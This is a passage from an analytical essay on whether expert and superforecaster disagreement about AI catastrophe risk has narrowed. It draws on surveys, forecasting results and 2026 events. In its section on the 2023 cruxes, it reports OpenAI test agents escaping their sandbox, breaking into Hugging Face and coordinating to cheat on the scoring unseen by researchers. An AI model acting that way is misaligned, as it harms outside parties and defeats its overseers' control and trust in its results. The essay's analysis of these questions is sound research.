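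The audience was also unusual. People chose to come to a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%, compared with about 50% in this audience. Kestin and Soares note that the condition about unimpeded development may have raised the audience's figure. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which just over half gave a probability of at least 10%. So even the experts at Harvard were probably not typical of their field, and the event provides very little evidence of how a convinced sceptic would have reacted.

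One author was the speaker and the other was the moderator, so neither was a disinterested judge. They asked for anonymous answers, which reduces but does not remove the pressure to please a speaker. They asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments might have convinced some people that they had known less than they thought.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely if people's chances of moving up and down were unequal as if they were equal. The calculation uses the best-fitting proportion and treats the attendees as independent, although they all heard the same speaker in the same room. The result is good evidence that this audience became more worried, but it does not show that the arguments were sound or that another speaker would have had the same effect.

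People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people were updating their beliefs. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Real learning could raise people's confidence, but so could a false explanation that fits the evidence well, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model.

Whether newcomers to AI safety become more or less worried as they learn about it may depend mainly on who explains it to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, which might suggest that explaining the subject would worry them more. The newcomers at Harvard did become more worried, but their initial estimates were about as high as everyone else's, so their lack of knowledge had not made them complacent.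 Hanania became less worried after learning more about the subject from two sceptics.

A better test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally able sceptic, and then have each group hear the other speaker. If newcomers simply followed whoever spoke first, the two groups would move apart and then back. If one side had the better arguments, both groups should end up closer to that side.

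Much of the apparent difference in open-mindedness between the Harvard audience and the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration comes from where the two groups started. The audience's rise from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same factor would raise an estimate of 0.10% to 0.13%, and the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Averages of many people's estimates do not convert exactly into odds, but the comparison suggests that an hour of argument did not have an extraordinary effect on the Harvard audience.

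## Whether new evidence on AI has narrowed the disagreement

The two sides' estimates of AI risk remained far apart after months of argument in 2022 and 2023. Since then, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and some AI agents have broken into other companies' computers. The parties can now learn from these events as well as from each other. The theorem on merging of opinions gives some reason to hope that people who see the same evidence will come to agree, but it sets no limit on how long that takes.

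### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The clearest surprise in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was how well AI did on four tests.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
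| score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts had thought each of the four results two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps two to four in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

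That evidence is also about how fast AI will improve, and the groups' views on that were already fairly close. A superforecaster who now expects faster progress can still think extinction is very unlikely.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On these questions, experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

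Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend.

The institute divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and found almost no correlation between accuracy and their estimates of any of the risks by 2100. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to existential risk, because participants differed so little in accuracy that even a real connection would have been hard to detect. But neither side can yet use its record in the tournament to claim that its long-term estimates deserve more trust.

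More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

### Closer on how much AI will matter

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute can ask the same people the same question twice, so drop-out need not distort the comparison as it did in the tournament.

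The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 made in summer 2025 with those made in April and May 2026. The sample included 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Panelists used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which places credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

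| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 because both groups moved up and superforecasters moved further. This looks more like two groups responding to the same news than like one persuading the other. The public hardly moved, so the gap between the public and superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

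Many individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by as much, so most of the large changes cancelled out. Two groups' averages can therefore converge while many of their members move apart.

Superforecasters now expect some milestones slightly earlier than experts do. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. That gap has gone, although the definitions differ too much to measure how far either group has moved.

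People can agree about the size of AI's impact and still disagree about its danger, since electricity and agriculture also changed the world. About 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Panelists gave separate estimates for a world where AI progressed slowly until 2030 and one where it progressed rapidly. These are the experts' medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

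| AI progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the median expert's odds of a catastrophe are more than five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, so learning how fast AI improves should matter a lot to that expert. For Yael, the concerned participant in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the odds would be only 1.8 times as high if METR found dangerous abilities as if it did not.

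Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed, in their written reasons, that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. The 2023 participants had been divided on this point, disagreeing about whether explosive economic growth would be a good or a bad sign. The panel still disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about much the same point, whether people will get a second chance.

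These figures do not show that experts have become less worried since 2022, when the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100. Those experts were a different group, from a narrower range of professions than the panel, and nobody asked them to assume a particular speed of progress.

Experts' medians alone cannot show how far superforecasters now are from experts. Both groups did, however, forecast a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore do not regard AI as harmless, and their disagreement with experts in 2022 was about much larger disasters.

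Experts also disagree widely among themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. This disagreement is about AI's mathematical ability, though, and is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

The panel's scenarios have drawn criticism too. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked each member to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. It then reported the experts' average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would.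 After critics including the blogger titotal pointed this out, the institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario assumed considerable progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee. A researcher at the institute replied that panelists could choose "slow" as the best match for an even slower future. The experts' 2% forecast of catastrophe therefore describes the risk in a world where AI is already a capable assistant, not the risk if AI stops improving.

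### Moving together without moving closer

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another expects it in 2045. If a new AI system impresses them both and each moves their date three years earlier, both have learned something, but they are still 15 years apart.

Well-known forecasters' AGI dates have often moved together like this. Most who gave more than one forecast moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Between January and April 2026, those who revised their dates moved them earlier again. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These forecasters define AGI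 differently, so the direction of their changes is more informative than the distance between their dates.

A much larger series of surveys shows a similar shift. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the year by which they thought this as likely as not:

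| Survey | Year given |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The forecast date in the question about tasks moved 19 years earlier over eight years. But in the 2024 survey, the forecast for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than the forecast for tasks. The change of wording therefore made about three times as much difference as eight years of AI progress. Two people who seem to disagree about dates may be picturing different achievements, and new evidence won't bring them to agree until they notice this.

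### Why biological risk was different

In a 2025 study by the institute, specialists and superforecasters largely agreed on how much AI might increase biological risk and how much safeguards might reduce it. The same kinds of people disagreed about extinction, so whether they agree probably depends partly on the question.

One likely reason is that both groups can use the same model of how AI could help someone cause an epidemic. A person has to obtain a pathogen, produce it and release it, and AI might make some of these steps easier. Forecasters can start from some history of epidemics and laboratory accidents, and researchers can test in a laboratory whether AI helps beginners. A forecaster who doubts that AI will ever pursue its own goals can still accept every part of this model, because a person is doing the harm. But the groups disagree about which steps an AI takeover would involve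 and whether the first one is possible.

The difference may also come from who the specialists were. Many of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament belonged to networks that took the danger of AI seriously, while people who study biological threats have not necessarily built their careers on that belief. To separate these explanations, the institute could ask biosecurity specialists about AI takeover and AI safety researchers about biological risk. If the nature of the question matters most, both groups' forecasts should be close to those of superforecasters on biological risk and further away on takeover.

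The agreement is encouraging because parties to a large dispute about AI risk may already be close on some of the smaller questions within it, and they can act on those without settling the rest.

### What happened to the 2023 cruxes

The most useful crux in the 2023 collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test came close to this scenario when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running the test did not know this was happening.

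OpenAI invited the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test would be scored so that they could cheat. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models.

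The incident does not settle the crux, which remains open until 2030. The agents escaped, worked together and gained access to another company's systems, but these accounts do not describe them keeping themselves running or resisting shutdown. In September, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, still described agents that earn money and buy their own computing power as a possibility.

Each side can also fit the incident into its existing view. A sceptic can say that the agents were cheating on a test, which is very different from trying to survive or rule. Someone already concerned about AI may be alarmed that the agents attacked a real company over something as trivial as a test score.

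Even a clear positive finding by METR might not have brought the sides together, since the estimates from the sceptic Blake and the concerned Yael imply that they would disagree more after such a finding. If the incident has made a positive finding more likely, the question that was meant to narrow their disagreement may now widen it. Asking the 22 participants for new estimates would show whether this has happened.

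In June 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Events rarely match the wording of a question written in advance, so people who already disagree can also disagree about whether the event they were waiting for has happened.

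Another leading crux for the concerned group was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The best-known change of view by an alignment researcher in 2026 was toward greater concern.

### Changes of view that people report

Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI alignment for more than a decade, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these figures were his personal beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. They imply that if the first year passes safely, the risk rises to an average of about 6% in each of the next two.

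He gave two main reasons. AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, which could lead to more progress in six months than in the nearly ten years before. And developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and recent incidents suggest this may lead the agents to undermine human control.

How much Christiano changed his mind is less clear. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, calls him a longstanding believer in a gradual take-off, in which AI improves over years rather than in one sudden leap. One commenter on Christiano's statement remembers him as a leading proponent of the view that alignment was relatively easy. Another points to a 2016 essay in which he was already unhappy about the level of risk. Both may be right. In his statement he stresses how soon the danger might arrive, and he could have worried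 for years while expecting more time to deal with it.

If so, he has moved closer to people such as Yudkowsky, who have long feared a sudden take-off, and further from those who think there is little to fear. A change of view like this can narrow the disagreement among worried people while widening their disagreement with sceptics.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman draws a weaker conclusion from similar evidence. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) discusses AI systems that can already propose and test improvements to themselves, but points out that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Christiano also describes the evidence for such an acceleration as very uncertain. They differ less about what researchers have observed than about how much weight to give a possibility that nobody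 has ruled out.

Worried researchers also disagree widely with each other. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. The odds at 50% are nine times the odds at 10%, a slightly larger ratio than the one between experts and superforecasters at the end of the 2022 tournament. However, these researchers may have had different periods in mind, and "10% or more" could mean a figure well above 10%.

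Such statements are poor evidence of how opinion as a whole has changed. Journalists are more likely to report on an AI researcher who has become alarmed than on one who has stayed calm. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

### What wider surveys add

The latest AI Impacts survey reached many more people. In 2024 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Kestin and Soares, the median answer to the same question in 2023 was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The average rose much less, to 18.3%, which suggests that most of the change was among people with lower estimates. That would be a form of convergence, but people tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

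Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to the Hugging Face incident or other events in 2025 and 2026.

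Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after those events. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over 40% gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe loss of power. This difference doesn't show that researchers became less worried, because the questions differ and, with 103 people, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

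The researchers Cybernews surveyed still disagreed after a frightening summer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. They also disagreed about whether AGI already existed, with 22% saying it did. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which leaves room to disagree about how wide the range must be.

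The respondents agreed somewhat more about what to do. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary pause, while a quarter preferred to keep the current pace. Some who favoured slowing down were probably not thinking of an AI takeover, since 38% of the sample saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.
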